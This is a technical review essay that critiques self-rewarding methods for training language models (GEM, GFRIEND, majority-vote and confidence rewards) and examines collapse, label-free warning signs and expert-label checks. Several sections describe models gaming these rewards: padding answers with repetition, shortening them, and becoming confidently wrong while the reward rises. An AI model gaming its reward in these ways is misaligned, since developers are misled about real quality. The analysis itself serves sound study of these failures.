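Sampling and scoring chains added 5.5 points on UltraFeedback, and switching from DPO to SEGA added another 2.6. Both terms of the score seem to help. But the researchers did not try ranking the chains at random, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the score. This control would be useful because some Qwen models improved on maths benchmarks even with random rewards.

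### What supervision GEM uses

In the talk's abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe refining preferences "without additional human labels". This is accurate for the scoring stage, but the full procedure relies on several kinds of supervision.

The largest is the starting model. Meta tuned Llama 3's instruct models with supervised training and RLHF, and its fine-tuning data included more than 10 million human-annotated examples. GEM's 3,000 pairs add little to that, so the experiments cannot show how GEM would work on a model with no earlier alignment.

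It is also unclear how many of the 3,000 labels came from people. GEM describes them as human preference comparisons, but according to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), about 93% of the initial data pool was Magpie, a collection generated by language models. Skywork's developers then filtered this pool to make the final data set, so the share in GEM's sample may be different.

The experiments used additional labels to decide when to stop training. For the general task, these labels came from a small subset of UltraFeedback, which was also one of the test benchmarks.

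### Comparison with the untouched model

The results table leaves out Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Meta released it. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025), published five months earlier by the same three researchers, reports that model's scores as 62.9% on UltraFeedback, 66.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 65.0% on RewardBench. The average is 64.8%, slightly above the 64.4% that DPO reached in the GEM experiments and well above the 58.6% for imitation. *RewardBench* (2024) independently reports 64.4% for the released model on its own benchmark.

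If the test conditions were similar, several of the baselines made the model worse or left it unchanged. GEM would still have improved it by about 11 points, a substantial gain, but its 17-point lead over imitation would overstate the gain from training.

This matters most for the claim that GEM works with very few labels. With only 500 pairs, GEM reached 63.0%, almost the same as the untouched model's 62.9% on UltraFeedback. Zhao and colleagues present the result as evidence of efficiency, comparing it with about 58.5% for IPO and 55.5% for PPO. At the rate Lyu and colleagues paid physicians, a developer could spend about $1,080 on 500 labels and barely improve the model's score.

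There is also some doubt about what the 500-pair figure measures. The paper describes UltraFeedback as the test set for this experiment, but the 3,000-pair result of 75.7% matches GEM's average over three benchmarks, not the 77.1% listed for UltraFeedback in the main table.

Poorly chosen settings may have weakened the baselines. GEM's experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001, and Zhao and colleagues mention no separate search for the other methods. *SimPO* (2024), which tuned each preference method individually, searched only rates between 0.0000003 and 0.000001, at most a tenth of GEM's. DPO is also sensitive to β: in *LSC-DPO* (2026), raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 cut the length-controlled win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 19.2% to 8.7%. A better-tuned DPO might have come closer to GEM.

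The maths results raise a similar question. Meta reports that the untouched model scores 79.6% on GSM8K and 30.0% on MATH, but after GEM training it scored 55.6% and 10.5%. The prompts differed, since Meta included eight worked examples for GSM8K and four for MATH. But *SimPO* reports 68.7% on GSM8K for the untouched model with five examples, which is 13 points above GEM.

One possible explanation is that the first stage damaged the model's maths ability and the later stages partly repaired it. Preference training can do this much harm. In the *SimPO* tests, DPO lowered the same model's GSM8K score from 68.7% to 49.8%. In *LSC-DPO*, however, DPO raised a Llama 3 8B model's score from 49.2% after supervised training to 55.0%.

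Alternatively, the model may have solved many problems but lost credit for how it presented its answers, since the GEM test read only the number after a tag marking the final answer. If so, some of the improvement would come from using the tag more reliably. Testing the untouched model with the same prompt would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does, GEM's 15-point gain over imitation on GSM8K is not evidence that it makes an aligned model better at maths.

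### The medical experiment

The medical experiment came closest to GEM's intended use. Zhao and colleagues compiled 3,500 items from iCliniq, an online medical question service, and used 3,000 for training and 500 for validation. GEM agreed with the preferences in the validation set 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for PPO with a reward model, 70.1% for DPO and 65.3% for imitation. The paper's written discussion swaps the PPO and DPO results, giving about 70% for PPO and 72% for DPO.

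With 500 items, chance alone can move these figures by several points. The 95% margin of error for GEM's result is

1.96 × √(0.782 × 0.218 / 500) = 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, which gives a range from 74.6% to 81.8%. If the results were independent, GEM's lead over PPO would be 5.7 points with a margin of 5.3, so it only just rules out no difference. Because both methods answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but it would need the individual results. The differences among the reduced versions of GEM, which scored between 73.0% and 75.0%, are too small to interpret.

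Three of the four figures also cannot be simple scores on 500 items. A score of 72.5% would require 362.5 correct choices, and 70.1% and 65.3% would also require fractional counts. The figures could be averages over repeated runs, or over both orders of the two answers, but the experimental description mentions neither.

The researchers also used the same 500 validation items to decide how many steps to train for. Choosing the step at which a model scores best makes its score somewhat higher than it would be on new questions. A separate test set would have avoided this.

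The main problem is that the source of the labels is unclear. The table refers to medical-expert preferences, but the data set description says annotation came "via experts or heuristic signals". A heuristic might be a rule that favours longer or more polite answers. The paper does not report how many labels came from each source or how often the experts agreed. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, any two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs. GEM's 78.2% may mean that its pairs were easier to judge, or that the model partly learned such a rule.

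The experiment shows that GEM can learn a particular set of preferences about medical answers, probably somewhat better than the baselines tested. It does not show how often GEM would agree with doctors. Zhao and colleagues also name law as a field that needs such a method, but they did not test it on any legal task.

### Two rewards that conflict

After defining the entropy score, Zhao and colleagues give a second definition of the reward:

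r = β ln π(candidate)

This is β times the log-probability the policy assigns to the whole chain. It favours answers the model is already likely to write, an effect called sharpening.

In the middle of a chain, the log-probability reward tends to penalize the uncertain tokens that the entropy score rewards. This is because, when a model samples a token from its own probabilities, the average value of ln p is Σ p ln p, which is minus the entropy. In the paracetamol example, the fork tokens would have an average log-probability of about −1.4 in chain A and about −0.4 in chain B. If the chains were otherwise alike, the entropy score would favour A and the log-probability reward would favour B. It is unclear which reward the experiments used.

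The choice also affects the claim that SEGA becomes DPO when there are only two candidates. With two candidates, the average reward lies halfway between them, so the loss is

loss = −½ (r₁ − r₂) [ ln π(1) − ln π(2) ]

Like DPO, this makes one answer more likely and the other less likely. But SEGA uses the model's own score to choose which answer to favor, whereas Rafailov and colleagues fit DPO to human preference labels.

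Suppose the policy gives a correct answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.4. With β set to 1, their log-probability rewards are −1.61 and −0.92, and their advantages are −0.35 and +0.35. SEGA therefore pushes the policy towards the wrong answer, while DPO, given a label for the correct answer, pushes it towards the correct one.

The size of the push also differs. DPO's push shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly, while SEGA's grows with the log-probability reward. If the probabilities moved to 0.1 and 0.5, the advantages would grow in size to −0.80 and +0.80. DPO also measures probabilities against a reference model, which SEGA doesn't use. The claim therefore holds only in the loose sense that both methods contrast two answers.

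Zhao and colleagues also claim to guarantee that training converges to a stationary point, where further updates no longer change the reward on average. This offers little protection against errors, because a policy that always writes the same chain is at a stationary point even if the chain is wrong.

### The vaccine example

One of the two case studies uses the question of whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A baseline model wrongly answers yes, with the claim that numerous studies support this. GEM's answer reviews the evidence, including the retraction of the original study, and concludes that there is no link. The wrong answer has an entropy score of 0.22, and the right one has 0.67.

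Zhao and colleagues say the wrong answer scores low because it is penalized twice, for showing no uncertainty in the middle and for being very confident at the end despite being false. The second penalty contradicts their formula, in which low final entropy raises the score. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is false.

The score of 0.22 also does not fit the explanation. If the wrong answer had no entropy in the middle, the fork term would be zero and the score could not be positive. The answer must have contained some uncertain tokens, unless the researchers rescaled the scores without saying so.

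In this example, the answer with more visible reasoning scored higher, which helped because the longer answer was correct. But a chain could also discuss the retracted study, show uncertainty over several interpretations and then firmly conclude that the vaccine causes autism. It would score high for the same reasons.

### Letting the labels sort the chains

GFRIEND, an earlier method by the same researchers, handles confident errors better because it keeps using the labels. The model takes a question with two answers and judges several times which is better, writing out its reasoning each time. A program then checks each judgement against the preference label.

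It also scores the model's confidence using perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability of the tokens. Correct judgements count as strong accepts if the model was confident and weak accepts if it was not. Wrong judgements count as strong or weak rejects in the same way. Each accepted judgement can be paired with each rejected one, so two accepted and three rejected judgements give six training pairs.

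Zhao and colleagues train on these pairs with DPO, multiplying each pair's loss by

w = ln(1 + e^(α × d))

where d is the distance between the two levels and α is a constant. Strong accepts, weak accepts, weak rejects and strong rejects can have levels of 2, 1, −1 and −2. With α set to 1, a pair of strong judgements has a weight of 4.02 and a pair of weak ones 2.13. A confident mistake therefore receives a larger correction than a hesitant one. GEM's score can do the reverse, as chain A showed.

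GFRIEND used the same starting model, 3,000 pairs from the same general data set, and 3,500 medical items from iCliniq split in the same way. Zhao and colleagues cite GFRIEND in the GEM paper but do not use it as a baseline. The table combines the published results.

| | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | RewardBench | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 62.9 | 66.4 | 65.0 | 51.0 |
| GFRIEND | 72.4 | 72.1 | 80.4 | 83.0 |
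| GEM | 77.1 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 |

GFRIEND averages 75.0% on the three general benchmarks and GEM 75.7%, but GFRIEND is almost 5 points ahead on medical preferences. This lead is uncertain because the two medical sets may have different labels. In the GFRIEND experiments, the unmodified model did no better than chance and supervised training alone reached 51.6%, whereas imitation alone reached 65.3% in the GEM experiments.

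Even so, a developer with 3,000 labels has no clear reason, based on these results, to replace them with an entropy score after the first stage. The labels are already paid for, and checking the model's judgements against them takes almost no extra work. GEM's scoring has a clearer advantage on unlabelled questions, because GFRIEND cannot sort judgements without labels. But the GEM paper does not report a separate test in which most of the training questions were unlabelled.

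As of early December 2026, GEM had no known independent replication, and no known published work built on it. Zhao and colleagues promised to release their code. It could show which reward they used and their values for λ and m, and it would let others run the untouched model under the same conditions.

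## How training on self-judgement strengthens errors

In the GEM example, a single update favoured a confident wrong dose over two correct answers. Training repeats such updates hundreds of times, and each one changes the model that scores the next candidates. A mistake that wins the first vote is therefore likely to win later votes by a wider margin. He et al. worked out where this process leads and tested the result in a long series of training runs.

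### Why agreement rewards settle on the first majority answer

The derivation starts from the result behind DPO, that the best policy multiplies each chain's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Here the reference model is the policy at the start of the current round. An agreement reward makes r equal to 1 for chains that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so only the majority chains gain the factor e^(1/β). If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds are p/(1 − p), and one full round gives

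new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

A real update covers only part of this distance, so e^(1/β) is the most the odds can grow by in one round.

Suppose β is 1, which makes the factor 2.72. The model gives 40% of its probability to a wrong answer, 35% to the correct one, and spreads the remaining 25% over several others.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
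| Correct answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All other answers | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

A five-point lead grows to 89 points after three rounds. If the correct answer had started at 40%, it would also have risen to 93%.

The argument assumes that the reference model moves along with the policy, the majority answer stays the same from round to round, and every update makes some minimum progress. Under these conditions, the probability of the first majority answer approaches 1. Chains that reach this answer keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so training does not separate good reasoning from bad among them. For example, training would favor the chain with inaccurate populations for the two Albanys as much as a sound chain that reaches the same answer.

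He and colleagues tested the prediction on four MATH problems, training on each separately with 1,024 candidates per vote. The initial majority answers had shares of 6.6% to 15.1%, which rose to 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 updates, and each remained the most common answer throughout.

Training normally uses far fewer candidates, which makes the majority less stable. With eight candidates and the starting probabilities in the table, the correct answer would get more votes than the wrong one about 36% of the time and tie with it another 16%. On a close question, the first few votes could lead training to reinforce either answer, although the one that was more common at the start is more likely to win.

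The moving reference model also lets the wrong answer keep gaining probability. RLHF usually measures the penalty against a fixed model, which would stop the wrong answer's probability at 64% when β is 1. But developers tend to use a much weaker penalty. When β is 0.005, e^(1/β) is about 10^87, so even a fixed reference leaves the other answers with almost no probability. He and colleagues used no penalty in most of their training runs, and adding one of this strength delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

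The argument extends to rewards based on probability or entropy, though only as a proof sketch. These rewards give higher scores to text the model is already likely to produce, so training makes that text even more likely. Self-certainty does not fit the sketch, because a model can be very confident about its next word at every point in a text it would rarely write. Written judgements also fall outside the analysis, but a judge that favours its own mistakes could create a similar feedback loop.

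### The rise and fall of accuracy

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, and DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on majority votes and another on the true answers, then tested both on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the copy trained on votes did as well as the other and sometimes better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

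To find out whether poor settings were to blame, they varied the temperature, the penalty, the number of candidates and the number of updates made from each batch of votes. The last two had large effects. Training collapsed within 20 steps when they made 64 updates from each batch instead of one. It also collapsed sooner with more candidates, even though these make each vote more reliable. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 candidates and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass over the data with eight. This is probably because a larger vote picks the same winner more consistently and so reinforces it faster.

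Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. He et al. conclude that the starting model, rather than engineering choices, determines when collapse happens. Their runs only partly support this, since a single setting could bring collapse forward to step 20. The evidence that collapse eventually happens is stronger, at least for a data set of this size.

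In a separate experiment, the researchers picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained the model on each one alone for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct and only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In both improved cases, the candidate with the highest reward had usually been correct, even though the greedy answer was not.

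If training rarely corrects an answer, the early rise in accuracy needs another explanation. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the format of the answers. This group, which is separate from those behind EMPO and step-by-step judging, used three confidence rewards to train pretrained Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined. For Qwen2.5-3B, they sorted nearly 500 test answers by whether the result was right and whether it was in the required form.

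| Number of answers | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the required form | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right, in another form | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

A test that accepts only the required form would accept 28 more answers by step 20, although the model solved two fewer problems than before. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its categories add up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong answers.) Training on true answers also teaches the required form, which may partly explain why the two kinds of training look equally good early on.

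Better answer formatting cannot explain every gain from self-judging. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, which had already learned from a large amount of mathematics, kept improving throughout training. But an early rise in a benchmark score is weak evidence of better reasoning unless someone also counts the correct answers that the grading program rejected.

### Why small data sets seem safer

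He and colleagues also trained the model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 questions, always for 600 steps of 32 questions each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 questions with three random seeds and got the same pattern. This is surprising because the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

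They then tried to make training fail with a small set of 32 questions, on each of which a wrong answer had won a vote among 64 candidates with more than 40% of the votes. During training, which used eight candidates per vote, one or two of the 32 majority answers were correct at first and none after step 100. Even so, the model did not collapse, and its accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition.

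Their explanation is that a model trained on a small set of questions memorizes those answers and otherwise behaves mostly as before. As evidence, they measured how far the model had moved from its starting point on its training questions. After 600 steps, the distance was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. The larger distance with 512 questions fits the explanation, but a factor of two seems small to account for the difference between stable training and collapse.

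Local change also doesn't explain why accuracy on other tests improved. Learning the required answer format could be part of the reason. A chain that never states an answer in that format cannot match the majority, so training discourages it even when the majority answer is wrong. Another experiment suggests that sharpening itself can also improve answers to other problems. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-scoring candidate was mostly wrong. Each time, the same two other problems went from wrong to right. However, both had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so the experiment shows what happens when the model's confidence on the test problems is already well placed.

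"Safe" in these experiments means that accuracy on other questions did not fall, but the model did become certain of wrong answers on the 32 training questions. A developer who used test-time training on 100 real patient questions would care about the answers to those same questions, and the small size of the set would not protect them from such errors.

Using a small training set gave less protection in a study of programming. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four confidence rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench. The model still declined, though more slowly than when trained on 6,753 problems. With self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy on the 279 training problems fell from 16% to 10%. This does not directly contradict the maths experiments, because 279 lies between their largest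 stable training set and their smallest unstable one, and the models and rewards also differed. But developers can't treat 128, or any other training-set size, as a general limit.

### How questions affect one another

The theorem treats each question separately, so it cannot explain why the number of questions should matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) proposes that collapse spreads through parameters that affect many questions at once. For example, a model might develop a general leaning towards "yes", short answers, or one letter on a multiple-choice exam.

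Ding's mathematical model has N yes/no questions. The log-odds of "yes" on each question are

z = u + λv

where u belongs to that question alone, v is the shared leaning, and λ sets how strongly the leaning affects every question. With three candidates per vote, the average push on a question is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of "yes". A positive value pushes towards "yes". The push is strongest when p is about 0.79 or 0.21, and weaker on either side.

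Undecided questions amplify a shared bias, while confident ones suppress it. Suppose half the questions have p at 0.62 and the other half at 0.38. The pushes are about +0.057 and −0.057, so they cancel and the shared leaning stays at zero. If chance raises both groups by three points, to 0.65 and 0.41, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.044, and the leaning towards "yes" grows. If the groups instead start at 0.9 and 0.1 and rise to 0.92 and 0.13, the pushes are +0.062 and −0.084, which together reduce the leaning.

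The number of questions matters because each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives a contribution from every question. The more questions there are, the longer each takes to become confident and the more time the shared leaning has to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in at about

N = 2.6 / (λ²G)

where G is the logarithm of the strongest possible push divided by the initial one. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts out 62% sure of its preferred answers, G is about 0.51 and N is about 500. The simulations put the threshold at 536. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose almost to its maximum, because the model gave the same answer to every question.

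Learning to answer one question can also make the model surer of its current answers to others, so the questions all leave the undecided range sooner. In the same example, if this protective effect is a tenth as strong as the shared leaning, the threshold for collapse doubles to about 1,000 questions. If it is about a fifth as strong, no amount of data causes collapse. But the effect preserves whatever answers the model currently prefers, including the wrong ones.

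Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. It had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version collapsed more often as the number of training questions grew. A second version, designed to have no general bias towards one answer, never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back into this version, it collapsed too, and almost always did so when the bias was strong.

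This is good evidence that a shared leaning can cause collapse in a network, but the theory does not predict well when collapse will happen. Ding measured each network after brief training on answer labels and before self-judging began. Predictions from these measurements were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network had almost no undecided questions before self-judging, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding has not tested a pretrained language model.

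He and colleagues say that small sets are safe because they barely change the policy, while in Ding's theory the model settles on an answer to each question before a bias shared across questions can grow. One way to compare these explanations would be to check whether a collapsing model's answers to different questions become more alike, which He and colleagues do not report. In competition maths, where the answers are mostly different numbers, the shared bias might be towards a style of writing rather than a particular answer.

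### How much the starting model matters

Zhang and colleagues report that confidence rewards improve pretrained models but do little for instruction-tuned ones. They attribute this to a difference in initial entropy. To test this, they blended the weights of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each blend with self-certainty as the reward. The pretrained model and the blends with up to 15% tuned weights started with entropies between 0.49 and 0.83, and all improved clearly. The blend with 20% tuned weights started at 0.44 and the fully tuned model at 0.38, and neither improved much.

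He and colleagues found almost the reverse when they measured how long a model could train before collapsing. With majority voting, the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on reasoning chains still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time. A pretrained Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer. In both families, the pretrained models had higher entropy. This fits Ding's theory, since a less confident model has more undecided questions.

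Both findings can be true if how much a model gains is separate from how long it stays stable. A pretrained model can gain a lot by learning to finish its answers properly, yet collapse sooner than a tuned model, which has less to gain in this way. The claim that tuned models hardly benefit is still too broad, since Intuitor improved an instruction-tuned Llama model at maths.

A theoretical paper from February 2026 appears to disagree with both groups. According to Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, repeated rounds of self-rewarding overcome a poor starting model, whose influence fades exponentially. Their reward is the log-probability the model gives to a whole response, so the result does not cover written judgements like those in the original self-rewarding loop. For T rounds with n examples each, they prove that the share of questions on which the final model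 gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here κ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top response, so it is large when that model is unsure. The lowest probability that any top response has on any question in any round is c. The smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its closest rival is γ. The proof assumes that both c and γ stay above zero, that β is small, and that the model is able to represent the ideal policy it is training towards.

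The bound applies to the model's confidence, not to whether its responses are correct. Suppose a question has three possible responses with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is wrong. With this reward and β at 1, each full round squares the probabilities and rescales them. After three rounds they are 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. The model has improved by the theorem's measure, but He and colleagues would describe the same change as strengthening an error. The mathematics of the two papers is compatible, and the theorem implies that training repairs a bad start only if confidence is taken to mean quality.

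The claim that the starting model's influence fades is also weaker than it looks. The second term in the brackets, the only one containing κ, shrinks with every round. But the definition of c includes the starting model, so κ can never exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure on even one question, c stays small however many rounds follow.

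For long answers, the bound is of little practical use. If a model's top response is 200 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, the bound drops below 1 only with more than a billion examples per round, even if γδ is as large as 1. Fu and colleagues note that their theory matches the quick early gains and later plateau in published self-rewarding experiments. But the same pattern would appear if models learned the required form, or wrote longer answers for a judge that favours them.

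### How each reward fails

He et al. compared five rewards on the same model and data, tuning the settings for each. With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass over the data. The other three rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas.

Using the probability of a whole chain as the reward favours short answers, because every added token lowers that probability. The model trained on this reward learned to write very brief answers.

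Average log-probability and entropy do not have this bias, but the model can improve either one by adding predictable text. Suppose a chain of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 100 tokens that repeat an earlier sentence, each with a log-probability of −0.01, the average rises to about −0.26. Models trained on either reward filled their answers with repetition.

In the programming study, Jin and colleagues trained a model using either one of four confidence rewards or the results of running its programs against tests. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench when the model wrote 16 candidates per problem. Training lasted 150 to 200 steps with the confidence rewards and about 100 steps with the test results.

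| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | under 650 |
| Entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | about 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% | 13.9% | about 8,000 |
| Top-two gap | 15.0% | 13.3% | about 8,180 |
| Test results | – | 15.4% | about 5,300 |

Answers started at around 7,300 tokens. Three of the rewards lengthened them to the limit of 8,192, while self-certainty cut them by more than 90%. With eight or twelve candidates, the same three rewards instead shortened answers to between roughly 950 and 1,400 tokens. The paper is inconsistent here, though, since its main text says that all four rewards shortened answers to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100. Still, the same reward can apparently fail by lengthening answers under some settings and shortening them under others.

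Self-certainty did worst here, although it was among the most stable rewards in the maths experiments of He and colleagues. Lu and colleagues had also seen another Qwen model fall to zero accuracy within 80 steps when trained on it. The number of candidates probably does not explain the difference, because self-certainty stayed stable in the maths experiments with as many as 32 candidates. The programming study started from a model already trained to write long reasoning chains, so shortening them could reduce its accuracy more. No one has tested whether this is the cause, so developers do not yet have good reason to assume that a reward that was stable in one project will be stable in another.

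As the programming model grew more confident, the reward also became less useful for steering it towards correct programs. Training with self-certainty raised the scores of both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between them narrowed.

Switching to reliable rewards later did not always repair the damage. Jin and colleagues took models that had trained on self-certainty for different lengths of time and trained each for 40 more steps with test results as the reward. The model switched at step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, close to the 15.4% from using test results throughout, but the one switched at step 105 reached only 12.0%. Models trained on entropy recovered much better, reaching 14.8% when switched at step 105. Starting with a phase of self-judging did not improve the final result.

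### Warning signs that need no labels

A developer without answer labels can't measure accuracy but can still track reward, entropy, length and repetition. All four changed during collapse, but they can also change when training is going well.

The most obvious warning sign is a rising reward together with falling diversity, but this pattern alone is weak evidence about accuracy. Entropy also fell when He and colleagues trained with true answers, though more slowly. With 32 training questions, the majority-vote reward rose almost to its maximum and the model did not collapse. This reward increases when the candidate answers to a question agree, so some loss of diversity is expected.

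Falling diversity across different questions is more worrying. If a model used to choose A, B, C and D about equally often on an exam and now chooses B 70% of the time, it has probably developed a bias toward B across questions, unless the exam really does have that many Bs. This is easy to check, but balanced answers do not prove that training is sound. Ding added a bonus that rewarded the small Transformer for keeping its answers balanced. The answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because they followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

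Both increases and decreases in answer length can be signs of a problem. In the main programming runs, answers moved towards being very short or very long, whereas using test results as the reward kept them above 5,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw sudden drops in length together with extremely large updates to the model's parameters. But shorter answers can also be better. In the TTRL experiments, one model's answers became much shorter while its accuracy rose, apparently because it had learned to finish them. A developer who sees a large change in length should read some of the answers before deciding what it means.

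Repetition is a clearer sign of a problem, since repeated sentences rarely improve an answer. Jin and colleagues measured a repetition ratio of 0.001 near the start of training. It rose to between 0.017 and 0.030 with rewards based on confidence, but only to 0.002 with rewards based on test results. The ratio is easy to compute and rises well before an answer consists entirely of repeated text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest counting words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in the reasoning. During training with self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the fall in Qwen2.5-3B came in the first 20 steps, while its benchmark score was still rising, so the count may give an early warning. It could also give a false alarm, because a model that stops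 second-guessing correct answers will use fewer of these words too.

He and colleagues also tracked how often the reward was correct. They compared starting models by the step at which this rate fell below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. But measuring it requires the true answers.

The label-free signs all respond to changes in how the model writes or in how its answers are distributed, so they may not reveal an error that is spreading. In the example with β at 1, the wrong answer rose from 40% to 93%. If that answer were an outdated drug, recommended in a clear paragraph of normal length, the model would keep recommending it in the same kind of paragraph, only more often. The reward, entropy and length would look the same as for a model learning to recommend the right drug.

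## Using a few expert labels to test, anchor and stop training

A pharmacist who read a few of those answers would notice the outdated drug, which none of the model's own signals would reveal. A developer who can pay for only a few hundred expert labels must decide where such checks matter most. Some labels can test the model as a judge before training begins, some can go into the training data, and some can show when training has started to do harm. Most labels can serve only one of these purposes, because once the model has trained on a question, its answer to that question no longer shows how it handles new ones.

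### Testing the judge

Before training, experts can pick the better answer in each of several pairs, and the developer can measure how often the model agrees. Both answers in a pair should be ones the model wrote for the same question, since those are what it will have to rank. Almost any judge would look reliable on pairs of one excellent and one terrible answer.

The order of the answers also matters. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which changing the order was enough to make one model look better than another. The program should therefore show the judge every pair twice, once in each order, which takes no extra labels.

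Suppose the judge compares 200 pairs, each shown in both orders. On 150 of them it picks the same answer both times, and the expert agrees with 131 of those choices. On the other 50 its choice changes with the order, so it matches the expert in only one of the two orders. The judge agrees with the expert 78% of the time overall, and 87% of the time on the pairs where its choice was stable. The developer can train on the stable choices and either drop the other pairs or send them to an expert.

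The margin of error for 78% agreement on 200 pairs is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.057

or about 6 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 72% and 84%. That is enough to show that the judge does much better than chance. It also suggests that the judge agrees with an expert at least as often as two physicians agreed with each other in the study by Lyu and colleagues, which was about 70% of the time.

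A test set of this size is too small to choose between two good judges. If a second judge scores 74%, the two scores differ by only eight pairs. If the judges disagree on 40 pairs and the first is right on 24 of them, two equally good judges would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take more than 700 pairs.

The test is even less precise for rare errors. If only 20 of the 200 pairs involve a safety problem, 78% agreement on those pairs has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. A judge that never prefers a dangerous answer in the 200 pairs could still do so in about 1.5% of cases.

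Disagreement among experts also limits how high the score can go. Suppose any two doctors agree 70% of the time and err independently and equally often. Each doctor then picks the better answer about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match one doctor's labels only that often, and a score of 78% would be close to the maximum. A majority vote of three doctors raises the maximum to about 91%, but 200 labels would then cover only 67 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

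Training changes the judge, so the test result goes out of date. If training hasn't used the labeled pairs, the developer can test the updated judge on them again without collecting new labels. This shows whether the judge has become worse at ranking the old answers, but not how well it handles new kinds of mistakes in the updated model's answers. A long training run therefore needs some newly labeled pairs.

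### Translating the judge's labels

Some judges distinguish cases well but use a rating scale differently from experts. Van den Burg and colleagues correct this without retraining the judge. They collect the judge's label and a person's label for the same items, and use both to calculate a matrix:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Each row of Z represents one item, with a 1 in the column for the judge's label and 0 elsewhere. Y encodes the person's label in the same way. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

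Because each row contains a single 1, the result is a lookup table. For each label the judge can give, W holds the share of those items to which people gave each of their own labels, and the method picks the label with the largest share. Suppose a judge calls 60 patient questions "non-serious". A nurse calls 45 of them "not medical", 12 "non-serious" and 3 "serious". The shares are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, so the method changes every later "non-serious" to "not medical". Applied to these 60 questions, the change raises agreement with the nurse from 12 to 45, but it also labels the three serious cases "not medical", which is a worse error than "non-serious".

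The researchers tested the method on medical safety ratings, among other tasks. They used at most 100 labelled examples for each task, or a quarter of the data for small datasets. The table gives the percentage of ratings that matched the human label.

| | Response type, before | Response type, after | Risk level, before | Risk level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.6 | 79.9 | 39.7 | 85.0 |
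| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.0 | 68.1 | 43.2 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6 | 75.1 | 21.1 | 85.2 |

For response type, just one or two examples per category produced a large improvement. Putting one example of each label in the prompt instead left agreement at 12% or less.

On risk level, the three judges started up to 22 points apart and finished within 0.3 points of one another. This could happen if about 85% of the questions had the same human label and the method gave that label to nearly everything. The results table doesn't compare the judges with a rule that always picks the most common label. A developer should make that comparison and separately count how many serious cases the corrected judge finds.

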